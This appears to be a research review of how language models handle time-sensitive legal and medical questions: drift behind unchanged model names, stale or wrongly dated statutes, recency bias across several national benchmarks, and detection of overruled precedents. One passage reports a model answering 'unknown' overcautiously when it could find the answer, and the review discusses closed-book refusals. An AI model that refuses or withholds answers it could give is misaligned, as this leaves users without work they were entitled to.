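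These percentages overstate the instability that one user would notice, because a split of 19 to 1 counts the same as a split of 10 to 10. If a model favours one party 70% of the time, two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite answers 42% of the time. If it favours one party 95% of the time, they will get opposite answers about 10% of the time. All four models also date from 2024, and the questions were close calls on which experienced judges had disagreed. Answers about the tax rate for 2018 should be much more stable. The result still matters for questions about dates, because disputes over which event determines the applicable law can also be close calls.

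Newer systems can be very consistent on narrow tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which five models built to choose between two answers were each sent 50 items from a general benchmark twice. Four models chose the same answer both times for every item, and the fifth did so for 96% of items.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

Over weeks or months, the model itself may change. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term service drift for changes in behaviour caused by a provider's unannounced updates. Unlike a lack of recent knowledge, service drift can affect questions whose correct answers never change. In a well-known early example, which Zhang (2026) recalls in *Same Name, Moving Target*, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023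 versions. Its results on US medical licensing questions also shifted.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, for more than four months to find out how often hosted models change. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the next token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. One hosting company told them it makes changes regularly but would not describe them.

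*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting changes on eight of 53 low-cost endpoints over 23 days. According to the host's public changelog, one change occurred because requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters were redirected to a different model with 14 billion. A legal tool that kept using the old name would have switched models, presumably to one with a later training cutoff, without any change to its own software.

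Customers can often request a dated version of a model, which the provider presents as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether these versions stay fixed. Responses from one of OpenAI's interfaces include a code for the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of a model's responses.

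The answers did not necessarily change 163 times, since a new code may reflect only different hardware or serving software. The earlier monitoring detected no changes at OpenAI, which suggests that many such differences are harmless. But to find out whether a particular change is harmless, a customer has to repeat the relevant questions, because the code does not show this and the monitoring covers only single tokens, not legal or medical advice.

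### Clinical questions repeated over time

The longest gap between test rounds is in a Greek study of thyroid disease. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 12 patient scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. The scoring guidelines stayed the same, and the next American edition came out only after the second round, so the right answers had not changed.

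| Chatbot | Answers changed | Matched guidelines in 2024 | Matched guidelines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Copilot | 5 of 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini | 7 of 12 | 5 | 6 |

The chatbots improved overall, although some answers moved away from the guidelines. Five scenarios had two acceptable answers, so not every change was an error or a correction. The researchers asked each question once per round, so random variation may account for some of the changes. Gemini had also moved from version 1.0 to 2.5 between rounds.

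Over shorter periods, answers have changed less. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* tested 16 questions about a disorder of the penis on 27 November and 1 December 2025. Fourteen answers received the same accuracy rating both times, and the other two concerned diagnosis or treatment. *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* had a date-stamped version of GPT-3.5 read the same clinical notes in April and May 2023, at temperature zero. The two runs agreed on 91% of key details such as tumour stage. Because the notes had not changed, at least one run was wrong wherever they differed.

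Deciding whether an answer has changed takes judgment, because two answers can have the same accuracy rating but give different advice, or give the same advice in different words. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, two experts compared five answers to each of 79 questions and treated them as the same if a patient would understand the same thing from each. This test is closer to what matters in practice than checking whether the text matches.

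Total scores can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) repeated 600 Chinese medical licensing questions on newer versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek and described performance as stable. But if two versions each answer 90% of 600 questions correctly, as many as 120 answers could have switched between right and wrong. A hospital that has checked a model on particular questions needs to compare its answers to those questions after an update.

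### When the search results change

A tool with search can change its answer even if the model stays the same, because its index gains and loses pages and the ranking shifts. Sometimes the new result is better, as when the French tax authority published its revised page on the 2019 rate. For a question about 2018, however, many newer pages giving a rate of 25% could push the right document down the list. The tool would then answer incorrectly where it had previously been correct, even though the law for 2018 had not changed.

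To find out why an answer changed, a tester has to save the documents that the tool originally retrieved. Running today's model on those documents shows the effect of a model update, and running it on newly retrieved documents shows the combined effect of the update and the new search results. The tester also has to repeat each run, because answers can vary by chance. If 14 of 20 answers favour one party in March and 12 of 20 do in June, chance easily explains the difference. A fall from 20 of 20 to 12 of 20 probably means that something in the system has changed.

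## Do models apply the version of a statute that governs the case?

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice of termination had to do so in a document signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the Civil Code has required only text form, so an email is enough. In a test question that Prior and colleagues based on this amendment, a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant objects by email ten days later, and the landlord rejects the objection because it has no signature. The objection is valid, but a model trained only on text from before the amendment has learned the old rule, under which it would be invalid.

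Legal benchmarks have rarely tested whether models apply the version of a statute that governs the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only nine record which version is cited. Most of the evidence comes from a handful of studies published in 2026.

### German questions with a single date

Prior and colleagues had a model, Gemini 3 Pro, write 697 questions from old and new versions of six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected questions for which both versions gave the same result, so an answer that applies the wrong version should reach the wrong conclusion. The accepted questions are of three types:

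- In 115 questions, an amendment took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoff of the models tested, and the new version governs. The tenancy question is one of these, and they test for staleness.
- In 113, an older version of one provision governs. For example, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 let the police order such samples themselves.
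- In 84, the answer combines several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because parliament raised the cap to €1.5 million later.

The researchers tested the models closed book, with web search, and with two forms of date-conditioned retrieval. In both forms, the model names the applicable statute and software filters by the date it finds in the question. One form then fetches the provisions most similar to the question. In the other, the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.

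The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct outcome. Where the two forms of retrieval gave different results, it shows the range.

| Questions | Model | Closed book | Refusals, closed book | Web search | Date-conditioned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 0 | 47% | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 22 | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older law, one provision (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 1 | 47% | 73% |
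| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 25 | 64% | 79–81% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 19 | 40% | 44–50% |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 3 | 39% | 57–62% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 11 | 64% | 74–79% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 14 | 30% | 39–45% |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. To check these grades, a legal expert independently scored 192 answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for the choice of provisions, so the outcome figures are the most trustworthy.

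The post-cutoff results are also the easiest to misread. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome closed book on 40% of these questions, yet none of its 115 answers earned full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model can also reach the right outcome by mistake, for example by calling the tenant's email valid because it overlooked the signature requirement. Since the reviewers had removed questions with the same result under both versions, a model that carefully applied the old law would have got nearly all of them wrong. Most of the 40% must therefore come from guesses and from errors that happened to give the right outcome.

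Full marks for reasoning are a strict standard, though. ChatGPT-5.1's average reasoning score was about 0.2, so some answers earned partial credit. Even with date-conditioned retrieval, it got 83% of outcomes right but earned full marks for reasoning on only 46% to 50% of its answers. A lawyer who copied its arguments into a brief would often include flawed reasoning.

### Refusals distort the comparison between models

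The closed-book prompt instructed the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. Because the prompt included no legal texts, following it literally meant refusing every time. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times, so the gap between their scores partly reflects how literally each model followed the prompt.

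On questions about one older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 14 percentage points. If the graders counted refusals as wrong, the lead falls to about 5 points when refusals are excluded, with ChatGPT-5.2 right in 50% of the answers it gave and Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek each right in about 45%. A refusal takes some of a lawyer's time, but a confident statement of repealed law can lose the client the case, so scoring them the same penalises the safer behaviour.

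With retrieval, the pattern reversed. When the software searched by similarity, ChatGPT-5.2 refused 20 of the 84 questions about several provisions, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused none. Prior and colleagues found a statistically significant decline from questions about one provision to questions about several only for ChatGPT-5.2 in this setting. Among the questions it answered, the model's accuracy fell only from about 80% to 75%.

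The strong results for retrieval come from favourable conditions. Each question states a date that simple pattern matching can find, and its answer lies in one of six statutes in a curated archive. When the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Even with the filter, DeepSeek got at most half of the older-law questions right, so a weaker model can still go wrong when the software has excluded every invalid version.

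### Chinese judgments from both sides of the Civil Code

Date-filtered search, as in the LegalSearch-R1 system, starts from a known reference date. Huang and colleagues tested the earlier step of working out from the facts which law governs. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half apply the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, and half apply the statutes it replaced, such as the Contract Law and the Property Law. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of provisions the court cited.

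The score for a case is a fraction:

score = provisions the model names in the version the court applied ÷ all provisions that the model or the court names

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that names both of them, plus an irrelevant one, scores 2/3. A model that names one in the old version and the other in its Civil Code version scores 1/2, and a model that names both in their Civil Code versions scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that the model named the wrong version, the wrong provision or too many provisions.

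The table gives average scores for nine models with their reasoning mode on or at its highest setting. The last column shows the effect of adding a reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
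| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Without the reminder, every model scored at least 0.70 when the Civil Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as a program that always cited the Civil Code would. The errors confirm the bias toward newer law. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of errors applied the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14% applied an older statute where the Code governed.

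The new-law column also helps clarify the ambiguous score. In that column, the models lost between 16 and 30 points out of 100 to all errors combined, including errors in choosing provisions. If the right provision is about as easy to find in the old statutes, the choice of version must account for most of the gap. That assumption is reasonable, since the Code kept much of the earlier law, but the study does not test it.

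Two features of the benchmark make the problem look somewhat worse than it is in legal practice. By design, it contains equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, although old-law cases become rarer as the years pass. Answers that name both versions are also marked wrong. Chinese courts may draw on the Code's more specific provisions in their reasoning even when the older law governs, so naming both is sometimes defensible.

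Newer models do better but still show the bias. Among the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort scored highest on old-law cases, at 0.41, compared with 0.68 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases, depending on the effort setting.

### Do the models know the rules but fail to use them?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have most of the legal knowledge they need but fail to apply it. Part of their evidence comes from two multiple-choice tests. In the first, the models read the text of 50 provisions and had to identify whether each came from the Civil Code or from an earlier statute. They got 88% to 100% right. The second had 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, and every model scored above 80%.

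Both tests offer two options, so guessing would give 50%. With only sixteen questions, a model that gets 13 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 54% to 96%. More importantly, the questions already contain the hardest part of the analysis. One question, about which law governs, includes the information that the facts arose before the Code took effect and that no exception applies. In a real case, the model has to identify that timing matters, pick the decisive event out of many, and check for exceptions itself.

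Recognising a provision is also easier than recalling its history. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models which version of a named Chinese statute was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered about 60% correctly, with or without extended reasoning. This may understate what they had learned, because most wrong answers across the models tested named the right statute with a missing or wrong version label. When asked only whether a named version was in force on a given date, the same two models scored about 65% without extended reasoning and over 90% with it.

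Models seem to have little trouble reading dates in a judgment. Li and colleagues found that, with reasoning, both models correctly calculated the number of days between two events in 98% of cases and put four events in order equally well. However, the questions named the events and did not test whether the models could identify the legally decisive one.

The reminder in the last column of the table is better evidence than the probes. It contains no legal rule and no hint about the particular case, yet it raised every model's score on old-law cases, mostly by 0.2 to 0.4. A model could gain from it only if it already had some relevant information. A longer version, which explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions, usually added little more. Qwen3-80B gained the most from the longer version and reached 0.51.

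But the researchers tried the reminders only on old-law cases. A model that responded by citing older statutes more often in every case would also have improved, and its new errors on new-law cases would have gone unmeasured. Their results for newer models suggest that this kind of shift explains part of the improvement. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to low effort, its old-law score rose from 0.12 to 0.41 while its new-law score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. If it had only cited older law more often in every case, its new-law score should have fallen about as much as its old-law score rose. It fell about a third as much, so the model also became better at telling the cases apart.

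The researchers' explanation fits Claude Opus 4.6 poorly. The model reached only 0.11 with the short reminder and 0.16 with the longer one. Either it lacked something that the probes did not measure, or a sentence in the prompt was too weak to change its usual behavior.

### When more reasoning helps

Without a reminder, extra reasoning had little consistent effect. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 on old-law cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.13 and 0.15, but GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 to 0.24. The highest score under the default prompt, 0.29, came from a version of the small Qwen3-30B that does not reason before answering. Huang and colleagues find this striking, but they give no new-law score for that version, so it may just cite old statutes more often, whichever law applies.

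Old-law scores had almost no correlation with results on general reasoning tests, between 0.15 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. With reminders, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. These figures are based on 13 or fewer model configurations, several of which are the same model with different settings. With 13 configurations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so only the highest values are reliable.

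Still, it is plausible that reasoning helps once a model has been prompted to consider time. Among the Qwen3-80B models, the reasoning version scored 0.03 without a reminder and 0.39 with one, while the ordinary version scored 0.08 in both cases. In four models that they ran themselves, Huang and colleagues also measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible next words when its reasoning mentioned a law or its validity. The reminders increased the spread, as would be expected if the models usually settle on the newer law too early, although greater uncertainty does not prove that a model compared the versions.

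*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean benchmark, also supports this explanation. It gave models a summary of a judgment and a description of how the law later changed. The models had to choose which of four combinations of act date and trial date would lead to the same result. Because the question describes the change, a model does not need to recall it.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Earlier law governs | Later law governs |
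|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 5% | 60% |
| Low | 43% | 75% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% |
| High | 49% | 77% |

Guessing would score 25%. When the earlier law governed, GPT-5 at minimal effort scored far below that, so it must have been systematically choosing a particular wrong answer. More reasoning removed most of this error, which it did not do in the Chinese test, presumably because the question here directs attention to dates. Gemini 3 Flash improved even more at low effort, from 20% to 72% on earlier-law questions, which left it ten points below its later-law score.

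The earlier-law questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to bias. Jung and colleagues point out that these questions often require combining the date of the act with the date of the trial, while the later rule is simpler to apply. Only eight of the 100 questions concern statutory amendments. The rest involve changed precedents or laws that the Constitutional Court struck down, and different rules on retroactivity apply to these.

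The experiments support a narrower conclusion than Huang and colleagues draw. Models often have the general rule and apply it when a question raises the issue of timing. Even then, the nine models in the main test scored at most about 0.5 on old-law cases, and nobody has shown how much of the shortfall comes from missing knowledge and how much from misjudging which event determines the applicable version.

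### Why the German study found little recency bias

Prior and colleagues also tested whether models favored newer law, and reported a significant effect only with web search. They compared scores on older-law questions about events before and after 30 October 2014. On average, the models scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher on the later events. With web search, the difference was 0.20 to 0.24.

This comparison measures whether older law is harder to get right. It cannot detect the bias that Huang and colleagues measured, because every question in it requires a version of the statute that parliament has since replaced. A model that applied today's law to everything would fail on events from both 2008 and 2020, and the two groups would show no difference.

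The closed-book results from the same study are compatible with a strong bias toward newer law. On questions about one older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 earned full marks for using the correct version in 35% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15% and DeepSeek in 12%. But Prior and colleagues did not record whether the wrong answers applied the newer version, and they did not ask these models matching questions under current law. The errors could also come from ignorance of the provision or, for two of the models, from refusals. The researchers call their evidence mixed.

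The difference with web search probably arises because search engines favour recent pages, which usually contain the current text. An amendment from 2020 will also have prompted news reports and law-firm newsletters that compare the old and new rules, while a version that expired in 2008 may be available only in archives.

Some tests have found the opposite error. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a Taiwanese benchmark, summarises an earlier study called LawShift, in which models had to predict judgments under amended statutes and fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. Models also gave outdated answers to the German post-cutoff questions. Both these results and the Chinese ones probably occur because a model tends to use whichever version of a statute dominates its training data. If an amendment came after the cutoff, the old version dominates. In the Chinese study, the new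 version probably dominated, because the Civil Code had been in force for several years and had generated an enormous amount of commentary by the time the models were trained.

If so, the direction of the error can reverse between model releases even when the law hasn't changed. Telling a model to prefer older law, or newer law, would fix the answers in one set of cases and make them worse in the other.

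### When the version in force is not enough

A system can select the version of a statute in force on the reference date and still give the wrong answer, because a transitional rule outside the main text may change the result. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) studied how Korean law decides whether a company is a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018. A company above the new limits in March 2017 could therefore still qualify. The provision was not in the main text of the statute but in the addenda, the closing articles of the amending decree.

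Bae wrote a program that applied the rules and compared its results with the status that 1,677 listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. Without the transitional provision, the program agreed with 83% to 86% of the disclosures for 2015 to 2017. Agreement rose to between 89% and 90% once Bae added the provision and a rule that companies may use a separate grace period only once. Using the right year's size limits mattered less, since applying the 2025 limits to every year barely changed how often the size test agreed with the disclosures.

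The disclosures are the companies' own assessments, and some are surely wrong. The transitional provision is also unclear about whether a company could claim the three-year grace period after March 2018, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question. In the 189 cases where this mattered, 130 disclosures fitted the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. A benchmark that accepted only one reading would mark a defensible answer as wrong.

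Bae also asked four models to write such programs from different selections of legal text. For companies that the transitional provision covered, the programs by Claude Opus 5.5 matched 35% of the 2015 disclosures when the model received only the correct versions of the main provisions, and 94% when it received a fuller selection that included the addenda. Gemini 3.8 Flash often did well without the addenda because it applied the ordinary grace period instead, which gave the same result. Under the stricter reading, the two rules give different results from 2018 onward, so a test limited to the earlier years would have missed the error. No selection of texts was better across all four models.

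In other areas, the current text of the law also contains the old rule. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to be allowed to offer them. The current regulation still states that the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery was 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. In the years when a minimum changed, Gemini's programs scored the same whether it wrote them from the current text or the text in force at the time, so a test built on this regulation would not show lower scores for using the newest version.

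American income tax has the reverse problem. Each autumn, the tax authority publishes the inflation-adjusted amounts for the following year, so when a taxpayer files a 2019 return in April 2020, the latest document contains the 2020 amounts. Bae checked 11 tax years, and the latest document issued before the filing date was wrong for every one. Choosing the document whose text names the tax year, or its replacement if the authority had issued one, gave the right document for all 11.

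## Can models tell whether a precedent is still good law?

Software can leave out versions of a tax article that do not apply because each version has a start date and an end date, but court decisions have no such dates. When a court overrules a precedent, the change appears only in the newer opinion. To check whether a case is still good law, a lawyer has to find the later opinions that bear on it and work out how each one affects it.

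Later courts can treat a precedent in several ways, and many of them leave it in force:

- A higher court **reverses** a decision on appeal in the same case.
- A court **overrules** a precedent by declaring, in a different case, that the earlier rule is no longer law.
- A court **distinguishes** a precedent by finding that the facts before it are different enough for the rule not to apply. The rule still holds for other cases.
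- A court **criticises** or **questions** a precedent by casting doubt on its reasoning, often because it has no power to overrule it.

An overruling may also affect only part of a case, as with *Chevron*, and sometimes the later opinion never mentions the case it undermines. In 2015, for example, Washington State's Supreme Court abandoned a rule that barred some employees from suing for wrongful discharge if they had an "adequate" alternative (Gallagher Law Library, 2018). The court named three cases that had developed the rule, but not *Weiss v. Lonnquist*, which relied on it. Searching later opinions for *Weiss* would therefore miss the 2015 decision that undermined it.

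### How citators work and where they err

Lawyers check whether a precedent is still good law with a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. The main American citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Legal editors read new opinions and assign many of the labels, and the service condenses the labels into a coloured symbol next to the case.

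According to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*, a red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer needs. Only Westlaw's Precision edition has a striped red-and-white flag for cases overruled in part. An orange icon covers situations like *Weiss*. If case B overrules case A, and case C relied on A for the same point, the icon appears on C even though B never mentions C. Thomson Reuters uses AI to find these cases.

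All these symbols describe a case's status today. To find out whether a lawyer was entitled to rely on a case in 2015, someone has to open the list of later decisions and check their dates.

Citators disagree more than their advertising suggests. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reviews Paul Hellyer's study of 357 pairs of cases. In each pair, the later case cites the older one, and at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had labelled the relationship negative. All three had done so for only 53 pairs (15%). Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds.

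Many of these disagreements concern mild treatment, such as whether a court distinguished a case or merely discussed it. Serious errors are rarer. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Every service gave at least one of them a label other than "overruled", and one did so for three. LLRX notes that such a mistake can lead to wrong labels on other cases.

The study dates from 2018, and the services have changed since. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, compared the two in *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026), using the first 1,000 cases that a search for "admissibility of evidence" found in both databases. Shepard's put a red symbol on 2.6% of them and KeyCite on 2.4%. The company concludes that the two services identify bad law at nearly the same rate. But it published only the totals, so the 26 cases Shepard's marked red may not include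 the 24 that KeyCite did. The figures are more useful as a rough estimate of how common bad law is. In search results like these, about one case in 40 is no longer good law on some point.

### Can a model recognise an overruling when it reads one?

A model that could read opinions reliably might do some of the editors' work. The easiest version of the task is to recognise an explicit overruling in an opinion that the model has in front of it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, a majority of the Court had stated expressly that it was overruling the earlier decision. The models received the full text of the overruling case, typically about 17,600 words including any dissents, and had to do three things:

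- name the case or cases that the decision overruled;
- confirm that it overruled a particular case, by answering "true", "false" or "unknown";
- reject the reverse claim, that the older case had overruled the newer one.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
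| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to confirm overrulings in different ways. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it answered "false" in 55 cases where the opinion it was given expressly overruled the precedent. A lawyer who trusted that answer would cite an overruled case. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only five times. Excluding "unknown" answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.

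Gemini was nonetheless too cautious. It correctly named the overruled cases for 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so in at least 73 pairs it could find the answer but did not confirm it.

Qwen3 had one of the weakest scores, naming the right cases only 2% of the time, even though it was among the top three models on a leaderboard for long documents. A result that low may reflect a problem with the set-up, such as the required output format, as much as poor reading.

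The correct answer was "true" for every confirmation question and "false" for every reverse question. The test included no later case that discusses a precedent at length and leaves it standing, so it measures how often models miss an overruling but not how often they report one that never happened.

### Older opinions and impossible answers

Zhang and colleagues also divided the naming task by the year of the overruling decision.

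| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 25% | 39% |

The other two models stayed below 3% in every period. GPT-5's drop from 82% to 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the 35% in the earliest period represents only six correct answers out of 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's much smaller decline could easily be random.

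The researchers attribute the pattern to archaic language, unfamiliar citation styles and training data dominated by modern texts. Models may also recall some overrulings from training. A model trained on thousands of articles about *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that overruled the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*, does not need to find the overruling in the opinion, but few people write about the overrulings of the 1870s. Because the researchers always gave the models the opinion, the test cannot distinguish overrulings the models found in the text from those they recalled.

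When asked which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which was not decided until 1925. The correct answer was *Crain v. United States* (1896). Yet the same model rejected 92% of claims that swapped the overruling and overruled cases, which are also impossible because they have an earlier case overruling a later one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can apply simple chronology when a question puts two dated cases side by side, but fail to when they also have to search a long opinion. That is plausible, but they give only this one example and no count, so the error may be rare. A few lines of code could also catch it by comparing the two years. That check would miss other mistakes, such as an answer that gave only the more recent of the two precedents that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled.

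GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, have since succeeded GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models handle an explicit overruling, and those models would probably do better.

### Classifying milder treatment

Explicit overrulings by the Supreme Court are the clearest cases. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested models on the full range of labels that citators use. They took 239 case relationships from Hellyer's annotations, excluding those on which experts might reasonably disagree and those whose later opinion they could not get from a free public archive. The models chose one of 16 detailed labels or, in a simpler version, one of five groups. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer considered acceptable.

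Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five groups, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, at 67.7%. These scores are less impressive when compared with always giving the most common answer. That would score 65% on the groups, since 156 of the 239 relationships are "limited or distinguished", and about 55% on the detailed labels, where the most common answer is "distinguished".

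The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did on each group. The severity scale is the researchers' own.

| Group | Severity | Relationships | Share it found | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (overruled, reversed, abrogated) | 5 | 30 | 70% | 84% |
| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 55% | 79% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 79% | 95% |
| Conflict with other courts noted | 2 | 16 | 75% | 35% |
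| Neutral | 1 | 10 | 50% | 33% |

The top row matters most to a lawyer. The model found 21 of the 30 invalidated precedents and missed nine. Some of the nine may not be real errors, because a few relationships have acceptable labels in two groups and the model could give only one. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

Ordinary accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so Demir and Canbaz also calculated an average severity error, the average number of steps on the scale between the model's answer and the right one. Mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral one counts as four steps, while mistaking a criticised case for an invalidated one counts as one. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, with an average of 0.39.

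This measure improves on accuracy but still understates the dangerous errors. It gives the same penalty for calling an overruled case "distinguished" as for calling a distinguished case "overruled", though the first error can lose an appeal and the second usually means a few minutes of reading for a lawyer. An average also hides rare errors. An average of 0.39 steps over 239 relationships amounts to about 94 steps in total. If the model had called all nine missed invalidations "distinguished", they would account for only 18 of those steps.

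The model sometimes confused a precedent with an argument about it. In one case, a court rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model wrongly concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. Other answers were defensible even though they differed from the answer key. One court described the results of an earlier rule as "unintended and inequitable" and declined to follow it. The model classified the rule as "criticised", while the answer key listed it as "not followed".

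Demir and Canbaz describe the input in one place as the paragraphs that discuss the precedent and in another as the full opinion, so it is unclear how much the models had to read. The task would be much easier with only those paragraphs. The researchers also used modest models, partly because they had free credits for them, and newer versions have replaced those models.

Running a citator is also harder than this test because most citations in real opinions are neutral, while every relationship in the data had already drawn a negative label from at least one commercial service. Of the 209 relationships that were not invalidations, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly labeled four, or about 2%, as "invalidated". If it did the same with ordinary citations, and the errors were independent, a sound case cited in 50 later opinions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate for ordinary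 citations is probably lower, since these 209 were unusually difficult, but a system that checks every citation in every new opinion still needs a very low error rate per citation.

Both experiments also gave the model the later opinion it needed. A lawyer's question does not include that opinion, so a model answering without retrieval has to rely on its training data to identify the overruling. For *Chevron*, that data would contain four decades of opinions that applied the doctrine and much less text written since it was overruled in 2024. Retrieval supplies the overruling decision only if the search finds it, and for a case like *Weiss*, a search by name will not find it.

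### Tests of commercial research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own the leading citators and also sell AI research assistants, so their products can look up a case's status instead of relying on the model. LexisNexis (2025) announced in August that its assistants display an orange "At Risk" symbol on a case that relies on a precedent another court has since overruled. The symbol helps a lawyer who notices it, but the model may not have used the warning when it wrote the answer.

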